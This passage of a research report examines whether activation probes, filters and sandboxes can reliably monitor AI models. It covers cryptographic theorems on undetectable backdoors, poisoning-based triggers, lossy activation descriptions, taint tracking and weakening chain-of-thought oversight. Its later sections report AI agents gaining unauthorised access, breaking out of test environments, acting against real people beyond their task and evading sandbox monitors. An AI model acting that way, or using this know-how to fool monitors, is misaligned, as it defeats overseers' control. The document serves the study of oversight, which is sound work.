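A small example shows how the check works. Suppose a and b are numbers between 0 and 1, and a violation is any pair that differs by at least 0.5. The probe computes s = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) and flags the pair if s is above 0.4. A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a violation that scores 0.4 or less. If a is at least as large as b, the second term is 0 and the score is a − b, which is at least 0.5 for every violation. If b is larger, the first term is 0 and the score is b − a, which is also at least 0.5 for every violation. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs and neither contains a counterexample, so the probe never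 misses a violation.

The solver succeeds here by splitting the problem into two cases at each ReLU, one where it is on and one where it is off. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of these cases, which is about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Solvers can often rule out most combinations early, but they aren't guaranteed to. A faster method tracks only the range of values each unit can take, like the earlier check for division by zero. In this example, it finds only that the score lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't show that violations score above 0.4.

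The description must also match the deployed system. Khatri found that the same prompt can get a different verdict when servers process it in a different batch, so a proof that assumes perfect arithmetic may not hold for the real probe. Any update to the model requires a new proof.

### No formula for "deceptive"

Most monitoring probes don't meet the first requirement. People can give examples of deception and write labelling instructions, but nobody has a formula that takes a transcript and returns 1 if it is deceptive and 0 if it isn't. A lie can be defined more simply, as a statement the model believes to be false, but this definition would still need a formula for belief in terms of activations, and the obvious candidate is another probe.

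A company can instead use a computable definition of V. For example, it could set V(x) = 1 whenever a particular language-model judge flags a conversation, and try to prove that the probe flags every conversation the judge flags. If the judge failed to flag a deceptive answer, that answer would not count as a violation, and the probe could miss it without contradicting the proof.

Most uses of machine learning share this problem. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that developers turn to machine learning for tasks that nobody can program directly, so examples replace a specification. If someone found a formula for deception that a computer could evaluate on a transcript, a company could use the formula itself as the monitor, and would need the probe only to save money or to get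 an earlier warning.

Some rules can be written as formulas. One example is "The next token is the command that deletes a file", because it refers only to the network's own output. A proof that a probe halfway through the network always gives warning of that token would be meaningful, but the company could not use it to determine which deletions are harmful.

### Proofs about false alarms

Researchers on self-driving cars have combined activation monitors with proofs since well before anyone used probes to guard language models. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor designed to warn when an image classifier receives an input unlike its training data. For each training image that the network classified correctly, the monitor stores a pattern of which units in a layer near the output were on. In use, it raises an alarm if a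 new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the class the network has chosen in more than a set number of units.

They call this monitor sound because it raises an alarm only when the pattern is new. That is nearly the opposite of soundness as this report uses the term, because it limits alarms rather than misses. Their results on handwritten digits show the difference. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the network's error rate of 1.19 percent.

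| Units allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 16% |

The guarantee holds in every row, including the one where the monitor misses 84 percent of the network's errors.

When Cheng later tried such monitors on a vehicle on a laboratory race track, small changes in lighting caused false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, removes many of these by calculating in advance how far small changes to an input can move each unit. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − y) has the value 0.8 for a training input with x = 0.5 and y = 0.2. If x and y can each change by up to 0.1, the value can lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so the monitor stores that range instead of the single value.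 No input within 0.1 of the training input can then raise an alarm.

On the track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62 to 0.125 percent, and the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised an alarm, which the proof allows. In the example, the input x = 0.9, y = 0.9 is far from the training input but gives a value of 0.9, so it passes.

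This guarantee can even be harmful against an attacker. If a violation lies within the permitted distance of a training input, the monitor is guaranteed to miss it. Many attacks on image classifiers work by making tiny changes to an ordinary picture.

### Rules that a solver can prove

A newer tool, *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), proves statements that link a network's activations to its output. It first collects activations and trains a decision tree on them, which yields rules such as "if these units exceed these values, the network answers 5". So far this resembles ordinary probing. A solver then tries to prove the rule for every input in a region around the training images that satisfy it.

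They demonstrate this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. That rule concerns the last layer, which has one number for each digit, so it is already close to the conclusion being proved. It requires the number for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the numbers for eight of the other nine digits to be at most 1,778.3, so the solver only had to rule out the digit 9. A rule for the digit 2, based on the 32 units one layer earlier, was much harder to prove. In 20 minutes, the solver excluded six of the nine wrong answers and ran out of time on the other three.

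The proved rule establishes that the network answers 5 whenever the pattern appears. A monitor that must never miss needs the reverse, that the pattern appears whenever there is a violation. Rules of the first kind can still be used to build such a monitor. Suppose the operator wants an alarm whenever the network answers anything other than 5. The monitor can stay silent only where the solver has proved that the answer is 5, and raise an alarm everywhere else. It can't miss, but it will raise false alarms. The rule covered 78 percent of the fives that the network read correctly in the test data, so at least 22 percent of them would set off the alarm. The guarantee also applies only to the network's answer, so the monitor could stay silent if the network misread a 6 as a 5.

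Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a larger model that matches pictures with captions, but they did not try to prove them. One rule predicted when CLIP would mistake a car for a truck or the reverse. Its predictions were all correct on the training data, but on new images only 36 percent were correct, and the rule caught only 8 percent of the mistakes. Without a proof, such a rule needs testing like any other probe.

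The size of the network is the main obstacle to proving more. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues put the limit for methods based on approximate ranges at about 10,000 hidden units, and exact solvers can handle only smaller networks. Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind several of the probes described earlier, has 80 layers with 28,672 MLP units each, or about 2.3 million units for every token, which is more than 200 times the 10,000-unit limit. Research in this area also usually tries to prove only that small changes to one particular input leave the answer the same.

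Bensalem and colleagues conclude that an absolute guarantee is infeasible in practice, mainly because a car meets situations nobody foresaw. They propose a monitor with a statistical guarantee instead, the kind that Gao and others calculate for probes. Unforeseen situations are less of a problem for a language model, because its possible inputs are all sequences of known tokens up to a known length. For a chat model, the missing formula and the amount of computation the check requires are more serious problems.

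### Why Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle

Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a probe can be proved never to miss. It rules out a perfect checker for all programs, including ones that can run forever on inputs of any length. It doesn't rule out a correct answer about one particular program, and people often prove things about particular programs.

A deployed language model is also much more limited than the programs in the theorem. Its weights are fixed, its vocabulary is finite and its prompts have a maximum length. If V is a formula, a simple loop can settle whether the probe ever misses: run the model and the probe on every possible prompt, and compare each verdict with V. The loop is certain to finish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody will ever see it finish. (An agent that can write and run its own programs, with unlimited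 storage, would be closer to what Rice's theorem covers.)

The question is therefore whether some method is much faster than the loop. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other search problems that are widely believed to have none. NP-completeness describes only the worst case, so a particular network and probe might still be easy to verify. Theorems from cryptography address the separate case of networks built to resist inspection.

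### What cryptography rules out

These theorems concern backdoors and disguised requests. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Each theorem assumes that some computing task is too hard for any efficient program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for a customer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task for the defender, who has the full network and must decide whether a single live input is the trigger. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that examine a language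 model's input or output text.

| Theorem | What the defender has | What no efficient defender can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | Answers to queries | Find one input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, two simple types of network | All weights and training data | Tell a backdoored network from a clean one | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |
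| Christiano and colleagues, general circuits | The full circuit and a live input | Recognise the trigger noticeably better than by guessing | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | The prompt | Tell disguised harmful prompts from innocent ones, if the filter is much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Ball and colleagues, attacker shares a secret key with the model | The prompt | The same, for every efficient filter | One-way functions exist |
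| Ball and colleagues, attacker uses the model's public key | The prompt and the public key | The same, for every efficient filter | Public-key encryption exists |
| Ball and colleagues, output filters | The prompt and the answer | Tell harmful answers from safe ones | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, however many processors the solver has.

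Most of these theorems don't apply to probes. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a customer can't find out whether a model has a backdoor, but a probe has a different task, which is to flag inputs as they arrive. Ball and colleagues study filters that have no access to the model's activations, and they limit their conclusion to filters outside the model. In their first theorem, the model has time to solve a puzzle containing a harmful request and the filter doesn't. A probe also uses little compute, but it reads the results of the model's computation. Once the model has solved the puzzle and begun to act on the request, its activations must contain the request in some form. The theorem doesn't establish whether a simple probe could read it.

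The theorem of Christiano and colleagues covers probes, because a probe is one efficient way to use a full description of the network and a live input. They also prove that a defender with unlimited computing time almost always succeeds if the backdoor changes the model's answers on a small enough share of inputs. In that case, the network and the input contain enough information to detect the backdoor, but extracting it takes too much computing time.

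They also prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that an efficient program can learn from examples. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, the defence takes very little computation. A trigger that affects few inputs usually lies at the end of a long series of questions, in either the original tree or the altered one. Only about one random input in a million reaches a particular answer that is 20 different questions deep, so a long path is suspicious. This detector uses the tree's path to its answer, much as a probe uses the internal activity of a network. It can still miss occasionally, and the proof assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, not by the attacker.

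These theorems show that a defender can't count on finding an efficient perfect monitor. They don't rule out that a perfect monitor exists. For a fixed network and a formal rule, some program classifies every input correctly, since it could simply store a list of all the violations.

### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about hard problems, so it's worth checking whether these theorems depended on it. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any true-or-false values for n variables satisfy a list of simple conditions. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than 0. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is faster than that for every such c once n is large enough.

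No theorem in the table assumes the hypothesis. One-way functions, digital signatures, public-key encryption, and the lattice and planted clique assumptions require only that the time needed to break them grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm can be faster than 2^(cn) and still be too slow by that standard. For example, one that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2^50,000 steps for a problem with a million variables.

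The known methods of obfuscation need a somewhat stronger assumption, that certain problems take at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. The new bound doesn't contradict this either, since 2^(n/log₂ n) eventually exceeds 2^√n, for instance. Time-lock puzzles depend on a separate question, whether extra processors can speed up one particular calculation. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, so any of them might still be false for other reasons.

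In practice, the refutation won't make networks easier to verify, although in principle it could have. A solver can translate its search for a counterexample into 3-SAT, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would speed up the search. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the algorithm that OpenAI published the same month and calculated that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

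### A probe has access to the key

Mickens's case against probes is based on language. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) instead uses cryptography to argue that no efficient probe can detect certain misaligned models. Haralambiev has in mind models that regard their harmful behaviour as good and so lack the inner conflict he thinks probes detect in liars. But his theorem assumes that a pseudorandom function determines when the model misbehaves, and it makes no use of the model's beliefs.

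A pseudorandom function takes an input x and a secret key k and returns bits, written F_k(x), that look like coin flips to anyone without the key, even after they have seen its outputs for many other inputs. In the simplest version of the argument, the model gives a harmful answer to prompt x if the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, and a harmless answer if it is 0.

The theorem is correct for someone who lacks the key and has only the new prompt. If an efficient program could predict the model's behaviour on new prompts noticeably more than half the time, it could also distinguish F_k from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption. Haralambiev then extends the result to probes. He reasons that the model computes its activations efficiently from the prompt, so the model's computation and the probe together would form an efficient predictor, which cannot exist.

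The extension fails because the model's computation uses the key. The theorem rules out predictors that work without the key, but a probe reads activations that nobody can compute without it. The model has to compute the first bit of F_k(x) to choose its answer. Suppose it stores this bit as a number, b, in one activation. A linear probe with the score b − 0.5 and a threshold of 0 is then right on every prompt, and ordinary training on labelled examples can find it. The pseudorandom function remains secure, because the probe is reading a bit that the model used the key to compute.

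Haralambiev acknowledges the gap in an appendix. His proof covers only observers who query the network as a black box. He conjectures that the result extends to observers who can look inside, which would require obfuscation. Obfuscation might hide the bit in the middle of the network, but his definitions also include an efficient test that recognises unsafe behaviour from the model's inputs and outputs, so a monitor could wait for the answer and apply that test. If harmful and harmless answers begin with different tokens and the model always picks the more likely one, even a linear probe on the last layer is enough, because the difference between the two tokens' scores is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Under these conditions, obfuscation could delay the alarm until the model is about to answer, but could not prevent it.

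The model in the theorem would also misbehave on half of all prompts, so ordinary testing would quickly expose it. In the paper's experiment, simple probes mostly failed to flag a hostile model that justified its hostility, but this isn't evidence that all efficient probes would fail.

Haralambiev suggests that ordinary safety training could push models towards triggers as complex as pseudorandom functions. A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) makes this less likely. It covers triggers that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Suppose that training on 10,000 labelled prompts produces a model that follows a secret rule 99 percent of the time on new prompts. The training procedure is then a program that learns the rule from 10,000 examples. No efficient program can learn a pseudorandom rule this way, so training can't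 have installed one. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and recover any rule it did install.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

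The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who writes the trigger directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It also assumes the rule exists before training begins, but in principle a model might develop a secret rule of its own, with its random starting weights as the key. Haralambiev lists as an open question how complex the triggers that models learn actually are.

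These objections don't apply to the theorem of Christiano and colleagues, which allows the defender full access to the network's internals and doesn't assume that a bad answer is recognisable as bad. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. They also note that anyone with the original key could easily detect the trigger, and that a developer with the training data and a record of the whole training process may have enough information to find one. A company that downloads a finished model from a stranger usually has neither the data nor the record.

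## Can reading a model in human concepts ever be a sound defence?

The theorems from cryptography concern models and prompts that somebody has built to hide something. Mickens makes a broader argument. If it is correct, it applies to every language model, including one that nobody has tampered with. He uses the term "linguistic illegibility" for cases where the words a model writes, or the words people attach to its activations, don't match its actual thinking. His argument has five steps:

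1. A language model computes with activations, not with words.
2. Words become activations when the model reads, and activations become words when it writes. These translations lose information.
3. Any account in words of what the model is doing could therefore be wrong.
4. A monitor that relies on such an account can never be completely sound.
5. Anyone who runs a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, therefore also needs protections that don't depend on reading the model.

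Mickens applies the fourth step to monitors that read a model's written reasoning, to models that criticise their own answers against a set of principles, and to activation probes for concepts that people define in words. He wants to add a more basic layer of protection beneath these defences without dropping them.

### How much do the words leave out?

The first step is correct for the work a model does between one token and the next. But a model that writes out its reasoning also reads it back, so part of its computation passes through language. Recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports tests of this and was published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra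 could solve maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

The second step is right that information is lost on the way out of the model, but none needs to be lost on the way in, because the model looks up each token in a table that gives every token its own list of numbers. On the way out, a choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that storage may hold nothing useful, but a single token can't convey everything in an activation.

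Longer descriptions also leave things out, and researchers at Anthropic have measured how much. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this roundabout design: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The researchers therefore count a description as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. With h for the activation, ĥ for the rebuilt version and h̄ for the average activation, the measure is

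fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The pair first learned from ordinary summaries of the text the model had read, and scored 0.3 to 0.4. Further training rewarded the first copy for descriptions that the second could use, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even the best descriptions left about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

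Some claims in the descriptions are also false. For example, when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, the description might name a king who did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But a language model writes the descriptions, and it can fill gaps from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) question whether such methods reveal anything about a model that its input alone would not.

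These results support the claim that translation into words loses information. They don't settle whether a monitor can work, because that depends more on which information is lost than on how much. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first has a variance of 1, the second is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, and the model breaks the rule whenever the second is positive. A monitor could detect every violation from a description that gives only the second number, even though that description explains only about 1 percent of the variance. A description that gives the first number exactly and omits the second would explain 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 99 percent, but wouldn't help the monitor detect violations.

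### Two states with the same score

The same thing can happen with a probe. Suppose again that a model misbehaves when the second number in its activation is positive, and that a probe has weights w = (1, 0). The states (0.2, 5) and (0.2, −5) both score 0.2, although the model misbehaves only in the first. A threshold below 0.2 flags both states and any other threshold flags neither, so the operator must accept either a false alarm or a miss. A probe with weights (0, 1) scores the two states 5 and −5, which separates them.

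Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment on Claude that comes close to this in a real model. After an intervention on its activations, Claude answered "Victor Hugo", a French writer, to a question that depended on recognising Spanish. Under the same intervention, it still continued a Spanish passage in good Spanish. Claude seems to use information about a text's language by at least two routes, one for writing and one for answering questions, and the intervention disrupted only the second. A probe that read only the second route could have reported the wrong language for what Claude went on to write. Because the intervention caused this mismatch, the experiment doesn't show how often the two routes conflict in ordinary use.

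A monitor that receives a reading of an activation, whether a score or a paragraph of text, can avoid all misses and false alarms if and only if no violation produces the same reading as a harmless case. If a violation and a harmless case share a reading, the monitor gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Otherwise, it can flag exactly the readings that violations produce. The reading doesn't need to preserve anything else about the activation.

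Mickens's fourth step therefore doesn't follow from the loss of information alone, and "never" is too strong as a claim about all probes and all concepts. In the three-unit network that adds i, j and k, "the first two numbers add up to more than 4" is a concept in human words, and a probe on the first unit detects it without error on every possible input.

### Possible errors and actual ones

Saying that an account in words "could be wrong" can mean two things. It might mean that some input exists on which the monitor misses a violation. The monitor would then be unsound by definition, but someone would have to show that such an input exists for the particular probe, and a general argument about lossy translation isn't enough to show that. It might instead mean that nobody has ruled such an input out. This is true of every probe for deception or for cyberattack requests, because nobody has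 a formula for either concept to use in a proof. But it implies only that nobody can guarantee that the monitor is sound.

Even this weaker conclusion means that a company can't promise its customers or a regulator that a probe for deception will never miss, and that it shouldn't design a system that is safe only if the probe never misses. The hardness theorems show that, in some circumstances, no efficient monitor could meet that standard.

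However, a monitor that offers no guarantee may fail often or rarely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) accepts that monitors of written reasoning miss some misbehaviour, as all other known oversight methods do, but still recommends investing in them. Jordan Taylor of AISI gave his personal view in May 2026 that AIs which deliberately do bad things can usually be caught today, for example because their reasoning shows it or because they admit it. He also warned that current conditions may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. Taylor is judging error rates, which can change from one model to the next, whereas Mickens's argument would apply equally to a monitor that misses half of all violations and to one that misses one in a billion.

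### Is a probe a kind of self-report?

Mickens classes probes with defences that rely on a model's "linguistic self-reporting". That description fits written reasoning better than it fits probes, because a model produces its reasoning as text and can leave things out. When AISI told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report changes that researchers make to their activations, states the general problem: "A verbal report is behavior, not proof of privileged internal access."

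A probe doesn't require the model to write anything about itself. If a model leaves its plan out of its written reasoning but the activations still contain the plan, a probe may find it. However, a probe still depends on language through its labels, and it can learn a shortcut, such as the layout of a benchmark. Direct access to the activations doesn't correct this mistake.

Mickens is right that both methods need a human word to correspond to something in the model. But that correspondence can fail for one method and hold for the other, which is a good reason to use both.

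Some methods fall in between, such as the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads activations while the model answers a question about its own honesty.

Natural language autoencoders are another mixed case. They need no labels, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, their descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes suspected, without writing it down, that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check this directly, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs, but they found that such suspicions appeared more often in tests than in real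 traffic, and less often after they made the test prompts more realistic.

The researchers also tested whether a description captured something the model uses. When Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, had the second copy turn both versions into activations, and steered Claude along the difference. This worked about half the time. The descriptions therefore capture some of what the model uses, but they are still verbal accounts that are sometimes wrong, which is the concern of Mickens's third step.

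### A rule about data

Mickens's main alternative is to restrict what a model's output can affect, regardless of the model's internal state. He proposes taint tracking, a software security technique that marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through every later operation. The aim is to find out whether marked data can reach a sensitive operation, such as running code (deepclause, *Static taint analysis for LLM agents*).

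Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox that can contact only three servers, whose names are in a file. The company's rule is that nothing the model produces may influence this file. To enforce it, the system

1. marks everything the model outputs as tainted;
2. marks the result of any operation as tainted if any of its inputs is tainted;
3. refuses any change to the file that involves tainted data.

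Now the model outputs the name of a fourth server. A script converts the name to lower case and saves it among some settings, and the next day another program tries to copy those settings into the file. The name still has its mark after each step, so the system refuses the change. It does this whether the model was planning an escape or trying to download a harmless update, and nobody has to interpret an activation.

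Data can also influence a program's output without being copied into it. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if the model outputs yes, write 'allow all servers'". A human wrote the words "allow all servers", so they carry no mark, but the model's output determines whether the program writes them. A sound tracker must therefore also mark anything a program writes because of a tainted condition.

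Such a tracker will raise false alarms. If a program multiplies a tainted number by zero, the result is always zero, but the tracker marks it as tainted anyway. The crude tool that checked a program for division by zero made the same trade-off. Taint tracking can be sound because there is a definite answer to whether the model's output could have influenced the file, and because the tracker flags every doubtful case.

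The guarantee holds only if the system follows every path from the model to the file, someone has protected the right files, and the sandbox software has no flaw that lets an agent change the file directly. The tracker misses the model's influence when an employee reads its advice and then edits the file by hand. Mickens also calls for robust virtualization, which gives the model a simulated computer of its own, and for outside auditors to check how companies configure their sandboxes.

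He argues that these measures would have mitigated recent escapes by leading models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents worked for days to gain unauthorised access to computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how Google's Gemini broke out of another organisation's test environment and hacked multiple companies. Better isolation is an obvious remedy for a breakout, but a more capable agent will also be better at finding flaws in the isolation.

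### How taint spreads

The practical drawback of taint tracking depends on what the system marks. Companies also want to follow confidential or untrusted data as it passes through a model. Any token a model reads can influence any token it writes, so the marks spread through the output. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) calls this "taint explosion". If an agent reads twenty public web pages and one confidential memo, its entire summary is marked confidential. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* considers this approach too conservative for applications that draw on varied sources.

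Researchers have tried to identify which inputs shaped an output, but this requires interpreting the model again. *Sightline* (2026) explains that a model's attention gives every input at least some weight, and that an input with very little weight can still decide the output. Removing an input and checking whether the output changes is also unreliable, because an input can decide the output even if the output would be the same without it. The model with two internal signals, A and B, had the same problem, because erasing A changed nothing when both were present.

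Mickens's rule avoids this difficulty by marking all of the model's output as tainted, regardless of its origin, but the difficulty reappears outside the model. A coding agent's job is to change software, and if the company runs the software the agent wrote, nearly everything those programs produce is tainted too. The company has to let some of this data through to benefit from the agent. A person or a monitor must then decide which parts are safe, which requires judging the model's work.

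### Harm that needs no escape

Isolation also can't stop a model from giving a dangerous answer. If a user asks for instructions for making a biological weapon and the model provides them, the output has only gone to the user, as the company intended. Blocking all output to users would shut down the service, and blocking only the harmful answers would require something that recognises them. Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests and Anthropic's probes for questions about weapons are meant to do this, so taint tracking can't replace them.

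An agent can also do harm with access that its operator granted. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a test of hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this type. Before resuming, it tightened the controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during the tests and reconsidered their design. Tighter controls reduce what an agent can reach, and monitoring covers the access that remains.

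### Proof that the check ran

A company that relies on a probe can at least guarantee that its server acts on the probe's result for each request. This can be hard because the server processes many requests together and reuses a finished request's slot for a new one. If the server stores running scores by slot, a new request may start with another user's score. The server may also release some text before the probe has finished.

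In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a system (LMSM) to prevent such errors. They modelled it on a part of Linux that checks each access to files and other protected objects against the security policy the owner has installed. LMSM keeps each request's probe scores with that request, records whether every required check finished, failed or never ran, and holds back the text until those checks allow its release. When the researchers removed the probe's evidence for some requests, the system refused all of them. When they switched off the safeguards that keep scores with their requests, the server released 878 harmful responses that the same policy would otherwise have refused. In these tests, the server kept at least 96 percent of its normal throughput with LMSM running.

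The record can be correct even when the verdict is wrong. With a policy based on probes, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on a small Qwen model fell from 39.4 to 3.3 percent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8 to 3.1 percent. The remaining attacks could succeed even if every check ran as required and was recorded correctly. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues distinguish "mediation correctness", whether the checks ran as required, from "policy effectiveness", whether the verdicts are right, and they claim a guarantee only for the first.

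The researchers also identify the limit of the comparison with Linux. When a program tries to open a file, Linux checks the operation it controls, as a taint tracker does when something tries to change a protected file. A probe supplies only a statistical signal about what the model is doing. LMSM ensures that the server acts on that signal, but an attacker who finds a prompt that the probe scores as harmless will get an answer. The researchers leave defending against attacks designed for a particular probe to whoever supplies it, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the server.

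### The case for another layer

Probes have become more attractive as a layer of defence because the main alternative is getting weaker. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one leading AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts and expected such oversight to erode unless developers intervened. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

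OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. The paper examined two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better tend to be better at the first, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the second. The paper calls these imperfect measures, and it names actions and activations as other things to monitor.

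Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about its own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, which it says makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Anthropic now runs some production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This position is closer to the weak hope for lie detectors, that they will help people find misbehaviour, than to the strong hope that they can establish what a model believes.

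The decline of written reasoning could also hurt probes. Researchers have used that reasoning to decide which answers are lies when training and testing probes. If models stop writing down their intentions, a probe may still detect them, but researchers will find it harder to show that it does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are already poorly understood.

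An extra layer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose a probe and a text monitor each miss 10 percent of violations, and an alarm from either stops the model. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of violations get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, 10 percent still get through, so the second monitor adds nothing. An attacker will look for cases that both miss. A second monitor can also add false alarms. If each flags 1 percent of harmless requests, together they flag between 1 and 2 percent.

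AISI's tests suggest that isolation can make monitoring easier. The institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 adds that the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 percent of all runs, and that AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. However, the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore help even when an agent could break out of it, because the agent has to do more, which gives the monitor more to detect. The monitor didn't read activations, so the results don't show how much a probe would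 have added.
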